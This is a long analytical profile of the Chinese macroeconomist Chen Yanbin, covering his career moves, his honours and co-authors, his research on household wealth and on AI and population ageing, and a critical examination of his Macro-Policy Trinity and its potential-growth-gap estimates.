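# Chen Yanbin: the career and work of a Chinese macroeconomist

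## Education, university posts, honors and co-authors

Chen Yanbin (陈彦斌) is a Chinese macroeconomist. He studies how fast China can grow as its workforce shrinks, who holds the country's household wealth, and how the state should steer the economy. He built his reputation at Renmin University of China in Beijing. By October 2023 he was a vice president of Capital University of Economics and Business (CUEB), also in Beijing. By October 2026 he had very probably moved again, to direct the Institute of Industrial Economics at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS). His signature proposal is the Macro-Policy Trinity (三策合一), under which the government would plan short-run stabilization, long-run growth and the repair of economic imbalances together.

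### Potential growth, the output gap and productivity

Most of this work uses a few textbook terms. The potential growth rate is the rate at which an economy can grow when it employs its labor and capital at normal levels. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce at those levels. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labor do not explain. It rises when technology improves or when the same machines and workers move to more productive uses.

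Economists connect productivity to growth with a piece of arithmetic called growth accounting:

g(Y) = g(A) + α·g(K) + (1 − α)·g(L)

Here g means a growth rate, Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is total factor productivity. The weight α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose α is one half and the workforce shrinks by 1% a year. This lowers annual growth by half a percentage point, and only faster investment or faster productivity growth can make up the loss. In *宏观政策“三策合一”新理论框架*, the article that lays out the Trinity, Chen (2022) counts human capital (workers' skills and education) as a further source of growth, separate from the number of workers.

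China's output grew 2.2% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and 8.1% in 2021, an average of about 5.1%. The 2021 figure was high mainly because the 2020 figure was so low. In *稳增长与防风险权衡下的宏观政策*, Chen Yanbin, Liu Zhexi and Chen Xiaoliang (2022) put potential growth at 5.3% on the same two-year basis and the 2021 output gap at about −0.2%. They measure the gap as the difference between actual and potential growth rates, whereas many textbooks use a percentage of the level of output. Economists can only estimate potential growth, and a gap of 0.2 percentage points is small compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate.

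### From Renmin to CUEB to the academy

Chen's early career is poorly documented. CUEB's *Research Summit Initiative* (2024), a profile from a series by the university's publicity department, places him in the generation of scholars born in the 1970s but does not list his degrees, where he studied or the dates of his time at Renmin. The author notes in his two 2022 publications give only a school, a postcode and an email address. It also remains unclear when he became a full professor and whether he held a leadership post at Renmin.

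A few points in Chen's Renmin period can be dated. Yang Ruilong, a senior Renmin economist, told a CUEB event in October 2023 that the Trinity was an application of a "Grand Macro" (大宏观) theory from ten years before (CUEB, 2023), which would put the start of that line of thought around 2013. By January 2018 a Renmin research group, also called Grand Macro, was producing an annual evaluation of China's macroeconomic policy. Renmin's School of Economics co-hosted the launch that month, according to *《宏观政策评价报告 2018》发布会在中国人民大学成功举行* (Collaborative Innovation Center for Socialist Economic Construction with Chinese Characteristics, 2018). Chen headed the team behind the 2022 edition, which still gives his address as the School of Economics at Renmin.

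The Trinity article of November 2022 lists the same address. It discusses the report to the Communist Party's 20th National Congress, which met in October 2022, so Chen was still revising the article within weeks of publication and kept the Renmin affiliation. This is decent evidence that he had not yet left, though journal addresses sometimes lag behind a move. On October 30, 2023, he appeared at the CUEB event as vice president and a member of the standing committee of the university's Party committee, the inner group that takes the main decisions at a Chinese public university. He therefore most likely moved in the twelve months between the two dates, but the date can't be narrowed further without an appointment notice.

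Chen continued to do research while working as an administrator. At CUEB he led the School of Economics' Macroeconomic Theory and Policy Research Team, which had more than 20 members, including seven principal professors. At the October 2023 event, a research launch, he presented an index report based on the Trinity.

The evidence for the newest post is thinner. On October 28, 2026, the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, ran a digest of an article on expectation management, which means steering what firms and households expect of the economy. *以加强预期管理提升宏观经济治理效能* (求是网, 2026) credits the article to Professor Chen Yanbin, director of the CASS Institute of Industrial Economics. The digest includes no biography and doesn't mention CUEB, so the professor could in principle be a namesake.

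The institute's director is probably the same Chen Yanbin, because the digest overlaps with the 2022 report in which Chen and colleagues graded Chinese policy. The digest covers expectation management, one of the report's seven headings. It also calls for linking the evaluation of policies before, during and after they take effect, and the report divides its own evaluation into the same three stages. If he is the same person, Chen became director after December 2024, when CUEB still presented him as its vice president. Whether he kept any title at CUEB is unclear. The institute studies industry rather than the business cycle, but the Qiushi article is about macroeconomic policy, so the new post does not seem to have changed his subject.

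### Honors and output

CUEB credits Chen with two talent titles and three prizes. One title is Changjiang (Yangtze River) Scholar, the Ministry of Education's best-known distinction for established professors, which helps universities recruit and keep them. The other is New Century Excellent Talent, from a ministry program that supported academics at an earlier stage; Li Jing, a colleague on Chen's CUEB team, also holds this title. The prizes include the Fok Ying-Tong Award, which an education foundation endowed by the Hong Kong businessman Fok Ying-Tong gives to young university teachers, and the Baosteel Award, which the steelmaker's education foundation gives to university teachers and students.

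Unlike the other honors, the Ministry of Education's prize for outstanding research in higher education is awarded for a particular piece of work. It would be the most informative item on the list about which of Chen's ideas other economists rated highly, but CUEB does not name the winning work or give a year for any of the five honors. The list does show that Chen received honors meant for promising younger academics as well as for established ones.

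CUEB also describes him as a second-level professor. This is the second-highest of four grades of full professor at Chinese universities, which give the highest grade to very few people.

The university credits Chen with more than 200 academic papers, nearly 20 of them in the *Economic Research Journal* (经济研究), and more than 10 monographs. It also says he has led more than 20 key and major projects funded by China's national social science and natural science funds. The *Economic Research Journal* is a leading Chinese-language economics journal, and Chen published his main papers there. Those papers are probably a better guide to his standing than the total number.

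These numbers come from a publicity series by Chen's employer at the time, with no list of publications to support them. The profile also gives totals for the whole research team (over 300 papers, over 30 monographs, over 50 projects), and the team's 300 papers include articles in newspapers such as *People's Daily*. Chen's own 200 may also include newspaper articles, but CUEB does not specify. The team's achievements include a 2016 report on upgrading Chinese manufacturing that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted. This was probably the work of colleagues who were already at CUEB, since the Trinity article gives a Renmin address six years later.

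### Public and editorial roles

Chen convenes the China Macroeconomy Forum, which issues the annual policy evaluations. He sits on the editorial board of the *Economic Research Journal* and writes a column for *Guangming Daily*, a national Party newspaper with an educated readership. The newspaper has also helped publicize his research. The chief editor of its theory department attended the October 2023 launch, and its website carried the report the same day.

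Chen is an editor of the journal that publishes his main papers, which raises the question of how it handles submissions from its own board. It is hard to criticize Chen on this point, since the date he joined the board is unknown and he thanks anonymous referees in the 2022 article.

Chen has been a policy consultant to the government of the northwestern province of Gansu and a chief expert on Marxist theory projects under the Communist Party's Publicity Department. CUEB says he has also attended expert symposiums with the premier. It does not record what he advised at them or whether anyone acted on his advice, so they are better evidence of his access to the premier than of his influence on policy.

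On March 29 and 30, 2024, Chen co-chaired the 364th Shuangqing Forum with two Peking University professors, Deng Xiaotie and Wang Pengfei. The National Natural Science Foundation of China holds these symposiums to decide which research areas to fund. This one brought together more than 40 scholars to discuss growth theory and the design of macroeconomic policy, at the intersection of macroeconomics and computer science. The foundation's deputy director, Jiang Song, wanted the meeting to set the direction of strategic funding for the next five to ten years (CUEB, 2024). Chen urged the participants to fit their questions to the digital economy, draw on Chinese practice and keep the work quantitative.

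In his closing remarks he named the topics he thought most important, including a rebuilt theory of growth, better policy design, the quantitative assessment of policy, and computational methods for macroeconomics. Several of these are his own research topics, and the same foundation had funded the Trinity article through two grants. This overlap is normal in a field where the leading specialists are also the leading grant applicants. Still, it means Chen has had some say in which topics other Chinese macroeconomists can easily get funded.

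The *Handbook of Chinese Economy* is part of a wider effort to develop "Chinese economics", a body of economic theory based on China's own experience. Chen brought together dozens of scholars to write the handbook, which is meant to collect the field's categories, contributions and frameworks. He also helped start the discussion about a textbook of Chinese economics. His theoretical work is part of the same effort. He offers the Trinity as a possible component of Chinese economics, and in the same article argues that it applies equally to the United States, Japan and Europe. These two aims are slightly in tension, because if the theory is as general as he believes, the national label describes where it came from and has no bearing on whether it is right.

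### Co-authors

Chen has written much of his work with a small circle of economists, several of whom share his grants as well as his ideas.

Chen Xiaoliang (陈小亮), of the CASS Institute of Economics, has worked with Chen Yanbin on both policy evaluation and the economics of ageing. He co-wrote the 2022 evaluation and has since developed the Trinity without Chen Yanbin as an author. In *宏观政策“三策合一”理论的政策协调思想及其对中国的启示*, Chen Xiaoliang and Wu Tao (2024) compare three views of how governments should coordinate their policies: conventional macroeconomics, modern monetary theory (a school that sees far more room for government spending than most economists do) and the Trinity. They conclude that the Trinity suits China's problems best. A grant for research into China's system of macroeconomic management supported both this article and Chen Yanbin's 2022 article. The comparison is a useful exposition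 but not an independent test, because it comes from inside the group.

Liu Zhexi (刘哲希) teaches at the School of International Trade and Economics of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing and was the corresponding author of the 2022 evaluation. In 2021, Liu and colleagues published work on why easier money in China does so little to raise business investment and household spending. Chen cites this work in the Trinity article to argue that the cause is long-standing structural and institutional obstacles that a central bank cannot remove.

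Chen Yanbin wrote a 2021 paper with Chen Weize (陈伟泽), who was a member of the evaluation team in 2022 and whose institution is unconfirmed. The paper supplies one of the Trinity's main components, the potential growth gap, which is the difference between the economy's actual potential growth rate and the rate it would have with an optimal economic structure. They estimated the gap with a band-pass filter, a statistical method that separates slow movements in a data series from faster ones. Chen Yanbin and colleagues used this method to estimate China's gap for 2021 at −0.12%.

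Lin Chen (林晨) co-wrote a 2019 article with Chen Yanbin and Chen Xiaoliang about whether artificial intelligence could offset the effects of an ageing population. Lin's institution is also unconfirmed. A Lin Chen and Chen Binkai (陈斌开), of the Central University of Finance and Economics, wrote a 2018 paper on the long-run effects of China's early priority for heavy industry. Chen Binkai is a different economist from Chen Yanbin, but readers looking up Lin could confuse the two. Chen Binkai's curriculum vitae, on the website of Peking University's National School of Development (北京大学国家发展研究院), lists a first degree in atmospheric science and a 2009 doctorate from Peking University, with Justin Yifu Lin as one of two supervisors.

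## From household wealth and inequality to AI and population ageing

In his research on households, Chen studied how changes in the whole economy affect rich and poor people differently. In 2013 he and colleagues including Chen Weize and Chen Jun published a paper in the *Economic Research Journal* on how inflation affects wealth inequality in China. Chen Xiaoliang and Wu cite it in their case against modern monetary theory. They explain that China has many low-income households, which keep a larger share of their wealth in cash. Cash loses value when prices rise, so inflation hurts poorer households more and increases wealth inequality.

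### Why one average household is not enough

In an invented example, one household owns 10,000 yuan, 60% of it in cash, and another owns 1 million yuan, 5% of it in cash. If prices rise by 5% and everything except the cash keeps its real value, the poorer household loses about 2.9% of its wealth and the richer one about 0.24%.

Many macroeconomic models use a single household to represent everyone. Such a model would merge these two into one household that lost about 0.26%, and inflation would look almost harmless. To find out who loses, economists need a model with many households that differ in income and in what they own. They also need one to predict some national totals. Rich households usually spend a smaller part of each extra yuan than poor ones, so a shift of wealth towards the rich can lower total consumption.

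The example leaves out debt. Inflation makes a fixed debt easier to repay, so a family with a large mortgage can gain overall. How much inflation widens the wealth gap therefore depends on how much poorer households owe as well as how much cash they hold.

In 2014 Chen Yanbin, Chen Xiaoliang and Chen Weize published a paper in the same journal on interest-rate controls and the imbalance between consumption and investment. Under a ceiling on deposit rates, savers earn less and banks can lend to companies cheaply, which tends to raise investment and reduce household spending. Chen Xiaoliang and Wu cite the paper in support of a broader warning that a developing country that promotes capital accumulation can end up with too little consumption and too much investment. The warning also applies to ageing, because more investment is an obvious way to make up for a shortage of workers.

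### What a shrinking workforce costs

In *养老保险制度可持续性的挑战与应对*, an article on pensions, the labor economist Cai Fang (2026) cites a forecast that people aged 65 and over will rise from 15.7% of China's population in 2025 to 23.9% in 2035. The workforce has already begun to shrink. According to *少子老龄化、工业智能化与宏观经济波动*, a study of falling births, ageing and industrial automation by Han Yonghui and Liu Yang (2024), the economically active population peaked at 801 million in 2015 and was 780 million in 2022. That is a fall of about 0.4% a year.

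The following illustration does not come from any of Chen's papers. Suppose capital and labor have equal weight in production:

Y = A·K^0.5·L^0.5

As in the earlier growth accounting, a workforce L that shrinks by 1% a year lowers growth by half a percentage point. To offset this, productivity, A, would have to grow 0.5 points a year faster, or the capital stock, K, a full point faster. After ten years, the workforce would be 9.6% smaller and output 4.9% lower than with a constant workforce. To close that gap, productivity would have to be about 5.2% higher or the capital stock about 10.6% larger.

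Neither is easy. Chen Xiaoliang and Wu estimate that the trend growth of China's total factor productivity fell from 2.4% in 2010 to 1.3% in 2022, so adding half a percentage point would mean raising the current rate by more than a third. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, making it grow one percentage point faster means investing another 3% of output every year. Most of that would have to come out of household consumption, which Chen already considers too low.

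By the same calculation, the actual decline between 2015 and 2022 reduced growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year, a modest drag so far, although this leaves out the effect of ageing on spending. Some economists reject the idea that ageing must slow growth. *中国式老龄化与经济高质量发展* (2025) counts 310 million Chinese people aged 60 and over at the end of 2024, but treats ageing mainly as the result of longer lives and therefore as an achievement. Han and Liu partly agree. They think longer lives need not burden an economy that makes good use of older people, but they attribute the loss of growth potential to falling births.

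### The 2019 paper

Chen Yanbin, Lin Chen and Chen Xiaoliang published "Artificial Intelligence, Ageing and Economic Growth" (人工智能、老龄化与经济增长) in the seventh issue of the *Economic Research Journal* for 2019. In Han and Liu's summary, they argue that AI can counter ageing by lowering the need for labor, raising the return on capital and raising total factor productivity. They also find that AI works clearly better than raising the retirement age.

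The equation above cannot represent a lower need for labor because it fixes labor's weight at one half. A model of AI has to let machines take over work that people used to do. If automation cut labor's weight to 0.4, for example, a 1% fall in the workforce would reduce growth by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.5. The loss would be smaller, but it would not disappear while production still needs people.

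A shrinking workforce leaves fewer people to operate each machine, which lowers the return on capital. Companies then invest less, just when the economy needs more investment. Machines that need fewer operators stay profitable, so companies keep buying them and the capital stock keeps growing.

Higher productivity is the most powerful of the three channels and the least connected to ageing, because it would raise growth just as much in a country with a young workforce. Whether AI can fully offset ageing therefore depends largely on how much productivity growth one expects from it.

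The same expectation affects the comparison with later retirement. Keeping people at work longer adds to the workforce, but the gain in growth ends once the retirement age stops rising. If a reform added 3% to the workforce over 15 years, the equation with equal weights would give about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year over that period. A model that assumes AI improves quickly can easily produce a larger gain than this. However, a government can set the retirement age by law, while it cannot decide how fast a technology improves. The result is therefore a good reason not to rely on later retirement alone, but a weaker reason to postpone raising the retirement age.

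The research on AI also links back to the work on household wealth. A higher return on capital benefits people in proportion to the capital they own, and poorer households own little. AI could therefore restore growth while widening the wealth gap.

Han and Liu cite a 2020 paper on household spending by Lin Chen and colleagues for the idea that AI could draw money out of property. Chinese investors long earned more from real estate than from ordinary business, and their money pushed up house prices. If AI makes factories and services more profitable, some of that money should move there, and property investment should hold down household consumption less.

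### A model in which the relief runs out

Han and Liu reach a less hopeful conclusion about automation. They build a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, a simulated economy in which households, companies and the government respond to random shocks over time. They estimate parts of it from quarterly Chinese data for 2001 to early 2023.

They describe two usual ways of putting smart machines into such a model. One divides production into tasks and asks what share of them machines can do. The other treats machines as a special kind of capital that combines with workers, and this is the one they use. In slightly simplified notation:

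X = [a·M^θ + (1 − a)·L^θ]^(1/θ)

Y = A·[h·X^χ + (1 − h)·K^χ]^(1/χ)

M is smart machinery such as industrial robots, L is production workers and K is ordinary capital. The first line combines machines and production workers into a joint supply of labor, X, and the second combines X with ordinary capital to make output. The weight a, which Han and Liu set at 0.12, measures how large a part machines play. They choose θ so that machines replace workers easily. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, companies raise the ratio of machines to workers by about 5%. Ordinary capital and X are much harder to substitute for each other.

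Research works differently in their model. People invent new designs without any help from machines:

new designs per quarter = b·Z·S^0.69

Z is the stock of existing designs, S is the number of research workers and b is the productivity of research. With 1% fewer research workers, the flow of new designs falls by about 0.7%, however many robots the factories have. Turning these designs into products requires additional research workers. About 3.3% of designs become obsolete every quarter, a rate based on the 7.6-year average life of a Chinese patent.

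Han and Liu then simulate a sudden fall in labor supply. Without smart machines, output is 0.02 percentage points below normal in the first quarter, later falls to as much as 0.06 points below, and stays below normal for the whole five-year simulation. With smart machines, output rises to 0.04 points above normal in the first quarter and almost 0.08 points above in the fifth. The gain disappears by quarter 17, and by quarter 20 output is 0.02 points below normal. The simulated shock is small, so the direction and timing of these responses matter more than their size.

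The early gain comes mostly from investment. Companies short of production workers buy machines, which raise output per worker and wages. But the number of research workers stays below normal throughout, the supply of new products shrinks, and the pay gap between research and production workers widens. When Han and Liu raise the machines' weight from 0.12 to 0.13, output grows more, but consumption hardly changes and production workers lose more jobs. This gives little reason to hope that AI will help household spending.

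Two features of the model produce much of its pessimism about the long run. The more important is the assumption that only people can do research. In Chen's account AI raises total factor productivity, whereas Han and Liu make lasting technical progress depend on a group of workers whom AI cannot replace. Under that assumption, a shortage of researchers must eventually hurt growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) give a general reason to take such bottlenecks seriously, suggesting that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Cheaper factory work would not help much if new ideas remained scarce. The argument loses its force, though, if AI also makes new ideas easier to produce.

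The other feature is that the shock is temporary. In Han and Liu's estimates, about half of a fall in labor supply is gone after one quarter and about 95% after a year. They assumed a persistence of 0.5 before looking at the data and ended with 0.48, so the data added little. But China's workforce is likely to shrink for decades. The simulation is informative about a brief labor shortage and the inventions lost during it, but its results five years after a temporary shock are a poor guide to the long run of an ageing society. A permanent decline might make the shortage of researchers worse, but it might also give companies a stronger reason to automate.

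The model's fit to past data is inconclusive. The version with smart machines reproduces about 80% of the actual variability of output, compared with 83% for a version without them. It fits consumption much better, as the version without smart machines overstates the variability of consumption by about 40%.

### Evidence from factories

Studies of robots partly support both sides. *失之东隅,收之桑榆*, a study of Chinese cities and industrial companies, finds higher labor productivity in older cities, mainly because companies there use more robots. It also links ageing to a smaller share of income for workers and to worse job prospects for less educated women. The productivity result supports Chen only in part, because output per worker rises whenever a company buys more machines, even if total factor productivity stays the same.

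Robots may fill vacant jobs or displace workers. *低生育率背景下人工智能的劳动力替代效应研究* compares 20 countries from 2000 to 2019 and finds that robots mostly fill vacant jobs where birth rates are low. Within China, the effect seems to vary by region. Han Yonghui, Liu Yang and Wang Xianbin (2023) studied 260 cities from 2012 to 2019 in *人工智能对区域经济增长的异质性影响与机制识别*. In the east, where labor is scarce and capital plentiful, 1% more robots per worker was associated with 0.22% higher GDP per head. The figure was 0.10% in central China and close to zero in the west. Average wages rose with robots in the east but fell in central China, where companies had less trouble finding workers.

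The eastern figure looks too large to be the effect of robots alone. China had 49 industrial robots per 10,000 workers in 2015 and 322 in 2021. If the 0.22% figure held for an increase that large, robots would have raised GDP per head by about half, more than China's total growth in income per head over those six years. Han, Liu and Wang tried to separate cause from effect by using robot adoption in European industries as a substitute measure, but cities that buy many robots probably have other advantages too.

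Lian Huijun and Fu Shengjie (2025), in *人口老龄化、机器人应用与企业价值链升级*, found that ageing held companies back from moving into more valuable parts of international production, partly by reducing their research and innovation. Robots generally made this worse, but they helped in the regions with the oldest populations. The findings are some of the better support for Han and Liu's worry about research because they come from company data rather than an assumption about what machines can do. They also fit Chen's more hopeful view in the places where workers are scarcest.

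In *人工智能、人口老龄化与经济增长*, a study of 28 countries, Sui Lei (2026) writes that it is still unclear whether, how and under what conditions AI can offset the drag of population ageing on economic growth.

### What AI meant in 2019

In much of this research, "AI" means industrial robots and automated production lines. Han, Liu and Wang measure AI by the number of robots, and the first channel in the 2019 paper concerns machines that reduce the labor needed for production. Language models have since extended automation to judgment and reasoning, and AI systems now do some research.

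This weakens Han and Liu's most important assumption, which they defended as true of the technology of the time. If AI can do part of the work of research, a shortage of human researchers matters less and Chen's productivity channel becomes stronger. Growth may still not take off. *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (2026), a policy note, contrasts two current views. Anton Korinek and others expect self-improving AI to make growth explosive, while Charles Jones expects "weak links", the steps that remain slow, to hold the economy back. Jones's view is close to the earlier argument about essential things that are hard to improve. Something else may replace research as the weak link.

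Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, criticize earlier studies for treating automation, robots and AI as the same thing. They add self-learning to a standard task-based model and find a greater risk of unemployment and unequal incomes than older models predict. This is probably because a machine that teaches itself can also take over the new tasks that displaced workers would otherwise move to.

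Bai and colleagues propose a planned reduction in legal working hours. Later retirement, which Chen and his co-authors compared with AI, would increase the work people do over their lives. Which policy makes sense depends on whether ageing removes workers faster than AI removes the need for them, and the answer could differ between a hospital and a car factory in the same city.

### From growth to the effectiveness of policy

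Chen's circle has since treated AI more briefly and ageing in more depth. In their 2024 article, Chen Xiaoliang and Wu mention AI in one sentence, as one of the revolutionary technologies that growth policy should speed up. The article also acknowledges two grants for research on ageing from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Grant 72073141 funds research on how ageing changes the effectiveness of China's macroeconomic policy, using both data and simulations. Grant 72342033 funds the design of the best policy framework for keeping an ageing economy in balance. The grant numbers indicate that they date from 2020 and 2023 respectively. The acknowledgment does not name the project leaders, so the grants show an interest in ageing within the group, but neither project is necessarily Chen Yanbin's own.

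Ageing could weaken both monetary and fiscal policy. Interest rate cuts work partly by encouraging people to borrow for homes and other large purchases, and older people borrow less. Retired savers may even spend less when their deposits earn less. Ageing also raises the cost of pensions and health care, which leaves a government less money to fight a recession. In 2021 Chen Xiaoliang, Wang Zhaorui and Guo Junjie examined whether ageing makes monetary policy less effective at supporting growth in China. In 2023 Chen Xiaoliang, Chen Weize and Chen Yanbin published a study of how total factor productivity affects that effectiveness. If low productivity growth makes new investment unattractive, companies may not borrow even when credit is cheap, and a central bank would then need help from policies that raise long-run growth.

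## The proposal to combine stabilization, growth and structural policy

The Macro-Policy Trinity starts from the idea that a central bank cannot always revive an economy by itself. In his 2022 article, Chen argues that after the 2008 financial crisis the large economies went through a new kind of recession, a "recession under structural imbalance" (结构失衡下的衰退), which conventional policy cannot end. He uses "conventional policy" to mean the New Keynesian approach that most central banks follow, which attributes recessions mainly to prices and wages that adjust slowly.

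### Three problems at once

In an ordinary recession, output falls below potential until lower interest rates or extra government spending bring it back, and potential growth doesn't change. In the new kind, output remains below potential despite heavy stimulus, potential growth itself falls, and the economy's structure is out of balance. Structure means the division of spending between consumption and investment, the distribution of income, the pattern of debt, and the size of finance relative to industry.

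Chen supports this with figures for advanced economies. Their output gap averaged −2.2% from 2009 to 2021, compared with +0.2% from 1990 to 2008, and their consumer prices rose by 1.4% a year, down from 2.5%. Yet the stimulus was very large. The US monetary base, the money created by the central bank, grew from 5.4% of GDP in 2008 to 17.2% in 2021. US potential growth, which had averaged more than 3% in each decade from the 1970s to the 1990s, fell to 2.3% in 2001–2010 and 1.8% in 2011–2020. The assets of the US financial sector grew from 185% of GDP in 1970 to 568% in 2020.

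These figures end just before the inflation that followed the pandemic. Chen Xiaoliang and Wu note that American stimulus pushed demand far ahead of supply after 2020 and caused high inflation, while potential growth barely changed. This supports Chen Yanbin's view that stimulus does not raise potential growth. It also weakens his claim that stimulus could no longer close the output gap, since a large enough stimulus evidently did.

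### How an imbalance feeds itself

The chain begins with unequal incomes, which weaken consumption. To maintain growth, the government turns to investment, above all in property and infrastructure, and the economy gradually comes to depend on it. Keeping investment high requires holding down the price of labor, which makes incomes more unequal and weakens consumption again. Chen calls the persistence of such patterns "structural stickiness" (结构黏性), a counterpart to the sticky prices of New Keynesian theory.

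If the central bank now cuts interest rates, much of the new money goes into housing and financial assets, because companies with few customers have little reason to expand. Rich households own most of these assets, so inequality grows. The next rate cut then does even less for consumption, so the central bank has to ease further for the same effect. If it holds back for fear of a bubble, output stays below potential.

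Each step is plausible, and New Keynesian models in which households differ support the link between inequality and monetary policy. But Chen does not estimate the strength of any step. The chain also fits China better than the United States, where he worries more about finance outgrowing industry than about excessive investment.

### Four growth paths

The potential growth gap is the difference between potential growth and what Chen calls the "reasonable" rate, which an optimal structure would allow. A negative gap means that imbalances are holding potential growth down. Chen illustrates the theory with a diagram of four growth paths that start from the same point. The growth rates in this table are invented.

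| Growth path | Invented rate | Policy that lifts growth to this path |
|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 4.5% | None (starting position) |
| Potential growth | 5.0% | Stabilization policy |
| Potential growth after better growth policy, with the same structure | 5.6% | Growth policy |
| Potential growth with an optimal structure | 6.0% | Structural policy |

In this example, the output gap is −0.5 percentage points and the potential growth gap is −1 point. Conventional policy would raise growth only to 5%. Better schools and more research could raise potential growth to 5.6%, but the economy would lose part of the gain as long as money kept flowing to the wrong places. Structural policy, such as transfers to low earners or taxes that favor industry over speculation, would add the remaining 0.4 points. After ten years at 6%, the economy would be about 15% larger than after ten years at 4.5%.

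Chen insists that the three policies must work together. In his view, correcting an imbalance eliminates jobs at first, so stabilization policy has to cushion the change. He also warns that growth policy can create new imbalances if a government uses heavy investment to push potential growth above the reasonable rate for years. If growth and structural policy made industry more profitable, new money would go there instead of into property, and the central bank could ease monetary policy more boldly.

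Chen estimates that China's potential growth fell from 9.7% in 2010 to 6.0% in 2019, while the output gap averaged only about −0.2% from 2010 to 2021. He argues that the gap was small only because actual and potential growth were falling together, so he favors stimulus even though a conventional economist would see little need for it. He wants stabilization policy to aim for an output gap of +0.3%, growth policy to concentrate on total factor productivity, and structural policy to begin with incomes and consumption.

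### A committee and a worked example

China already uses all three kinds of policy, but Chen thinks its government departments run them too separately. He proposes a macro-policy coordination committee that would define each department's job. It would also hold regular meetings to reconcile the departments' goals and choose tools that do not cancel one another out. An independent body under the committee would evaluate the results, and the committee would adjust its arrangements accordingly.

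Chen expects the extra cost to be small, because the departments already spend effort pursuing their goals separately, but he gives no estimate. He also does not explain how the committee would choose when goals conflict, for instance when a rate cut would protect jobs but raise house prices. The evaluators would work under the committee whose decisions they judge, which makes their independence doubtful.

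In *应对小微企业融资难题的政策效果评估与完善思路*, Chen Xiaoliang, Tan Hanyu and Chen Yanbin (2023) apply the theory to the difficulty small Chinese companies have in borrowing. Chinese authorities issued 92 policy documents on the subject between 2013 and 2018, most of them about banks and financial markets. At the end of 2020, small companies still obtained less than 40% of the bank credit they needed. The article traces the shortage to the growth model, in which property, infrastructure and failing "zombie" companies absorb credit, while weak household demand leaves small companies with few customers. Banks hesitate to lend to small companies because they survive for only 4.1 years on average, compared with 6.6 years for larger ones.

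Under the Trinity, growth policy would develop new industries so that local governments could rely less on property. Stabilization policy would support people who lost their jobs in the old industries, and structural policy would raise the incomes of small companies' potential customers. This proposal is more specific than the 2022 article, and it explains why cheaper credit alone may not be enough. However, nobody has tested the combined program, and the conventional measures had some success. The average interest rate on new loans to small companies fell from 6.54% in December 2017 to 4.82% in June 2022, and small companies' share of all lending rose from 5.9% to 10% between 2018 and 2021.

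### The model behind the potential growth gap

In *潜在增速缺口与宏观政策目标重构*, Chen Yanbin and Chen Weize (2021) derive the gap by adding long-run growth to a New Keynesian model. Households divide their working time between production and learning, and knowledge grows as follows:

H(t+1) − H(t) = γ·(1 − m)·N·H(t)

H is the stock of knowledge, N is total working time, m is the share of working time spent on production, and γ is the efficiency of learning. More production today therefore means less growth later. Because some companies cannot change their prices immediately, households divide their time differently than they would if all prices were flexible. The resulting difference in the growth of knowledge is the model's potential growth gap.

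If learning becomes less efficient for a while, people spend more time on production. Output then rises above potential and inflation picks up, while the growth of knowledge falls below its efficient rate. A conventional central bank would raise interest rates, which would lower output and inflation but slow the growth of knowledge even more. Chen and Chen Weize conclude that China should instead keep output slightly above potential for three to five years. They don't specify how far above potential in their conclusions, although Chen later credits the paper with the target of 0.3%.

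The conflict arises only if the fall in learning efficiency fades quickly. Following earlier research, the model sets persistence below 0.2, so more than 95% of the shock is gone after two periods. China's potential growth, however, fell for a decade. A series of short shocks could cause such a decline, but a single lasting shock would move both gaps in the same direction and make the case for a new target much weaker. In the paper's historical data, the two gaps clearly move in opposite directions in about 17% of years in China and 8% in rich countries.

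A bigger problem for the Trinity is that neither article formally models its central mechanism. The 2022 article attributes the growth gap to imbalances, but in the 2021 model the gap comes from sticky prices. That model has one representative household and no investment, since people consume everything they produce, so it cannot include unequal incomes or an imbalance between consumption and investment.

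### What the filter counts as optimal

Chen and Chen Weize use a band-pass filter to remove swings in output lasting two to eight years, which they treat as the output gap, and obtain potential output. They then remove swings of eight to fifty years as well to obtain the reasonable path. They acknowledge that they have to assume that the long-run average is close to the optimum, since they do not examine incomes, debt or consumption to decide what structure would be optimal.

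That assumption fits the theory poorly. If a country kept consumption too low for more than fifty years, the filter would count most of the damage as part of the optimum. A baby-boom generation that enlarged the workforce and retired forty years later could show up as a growth gap even in a perfectly balanced economy. The Chinese data cover 1952 to 2019, a period barely longer than one of the slowest swings the filter has to identify.

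The estimated gaps are also tiny. In the 2022 article, the US gap averages +0.072% in the ten years before the 2008 crisis and −0.059% in the ten years after it, a change of 0.13 percentage points. US potential growth fell by 1.3 points between the 1990s and 2011–2020, so the change in the gap accounts for about a tenth of the slowdown. It accounts for only about a quarter of the smaller fall of 0.5 points from the previous decade to 2011–2020. By Chen's own measure, most of the slowdown took place on the "optimal" path. In Japan, the country best known for stagnation, the gap widened by 0.04 points.

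Chen could answer that imbalances do most of their harm by making stimulus less effective, so much of the damage appears in the output gap. This is possible, but the potential growth gap would then be a poor measure of imbalance, and he would need other evidence to show how much of the −2.2% output gap is due to imbalances.

The estimates are also hard to trace. Chen credits the averages for the United States and other rich countries to the 2021 paper, which gives only standard deviations for them (0.39 percentage points for the United States, several times larger than either average). The filter needs three later years of data to estimate a given year, so the 2021 paper's estimates for China stop in 2016. But the 2022 article gives a Chinese average that runs to 2020, which must rest on forecasts or on a different treatment of the final years.

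Estimates from the same group of economists differ widely. Chen and Chen Weize estimate that China's output gap averaged about +0.9% in 2012–2016. The 2022 article puts the average at −0.2% for 2010–2021, which is consistent with the first estimate only if the gap averaged about −1% in the other seven years. Chen Xiaoliang and Wu estimate −0.70% for 2012–2023. The 2021 paper estimates that total factor productivity shrank by 1.64% a year in the 2010s, while Chen Xiaoliang and Wu found that its trend grew throughout. Differences in method and period probably explain much of this, but a government that aims for an output gap of +0.3% needs far more precise estimates.

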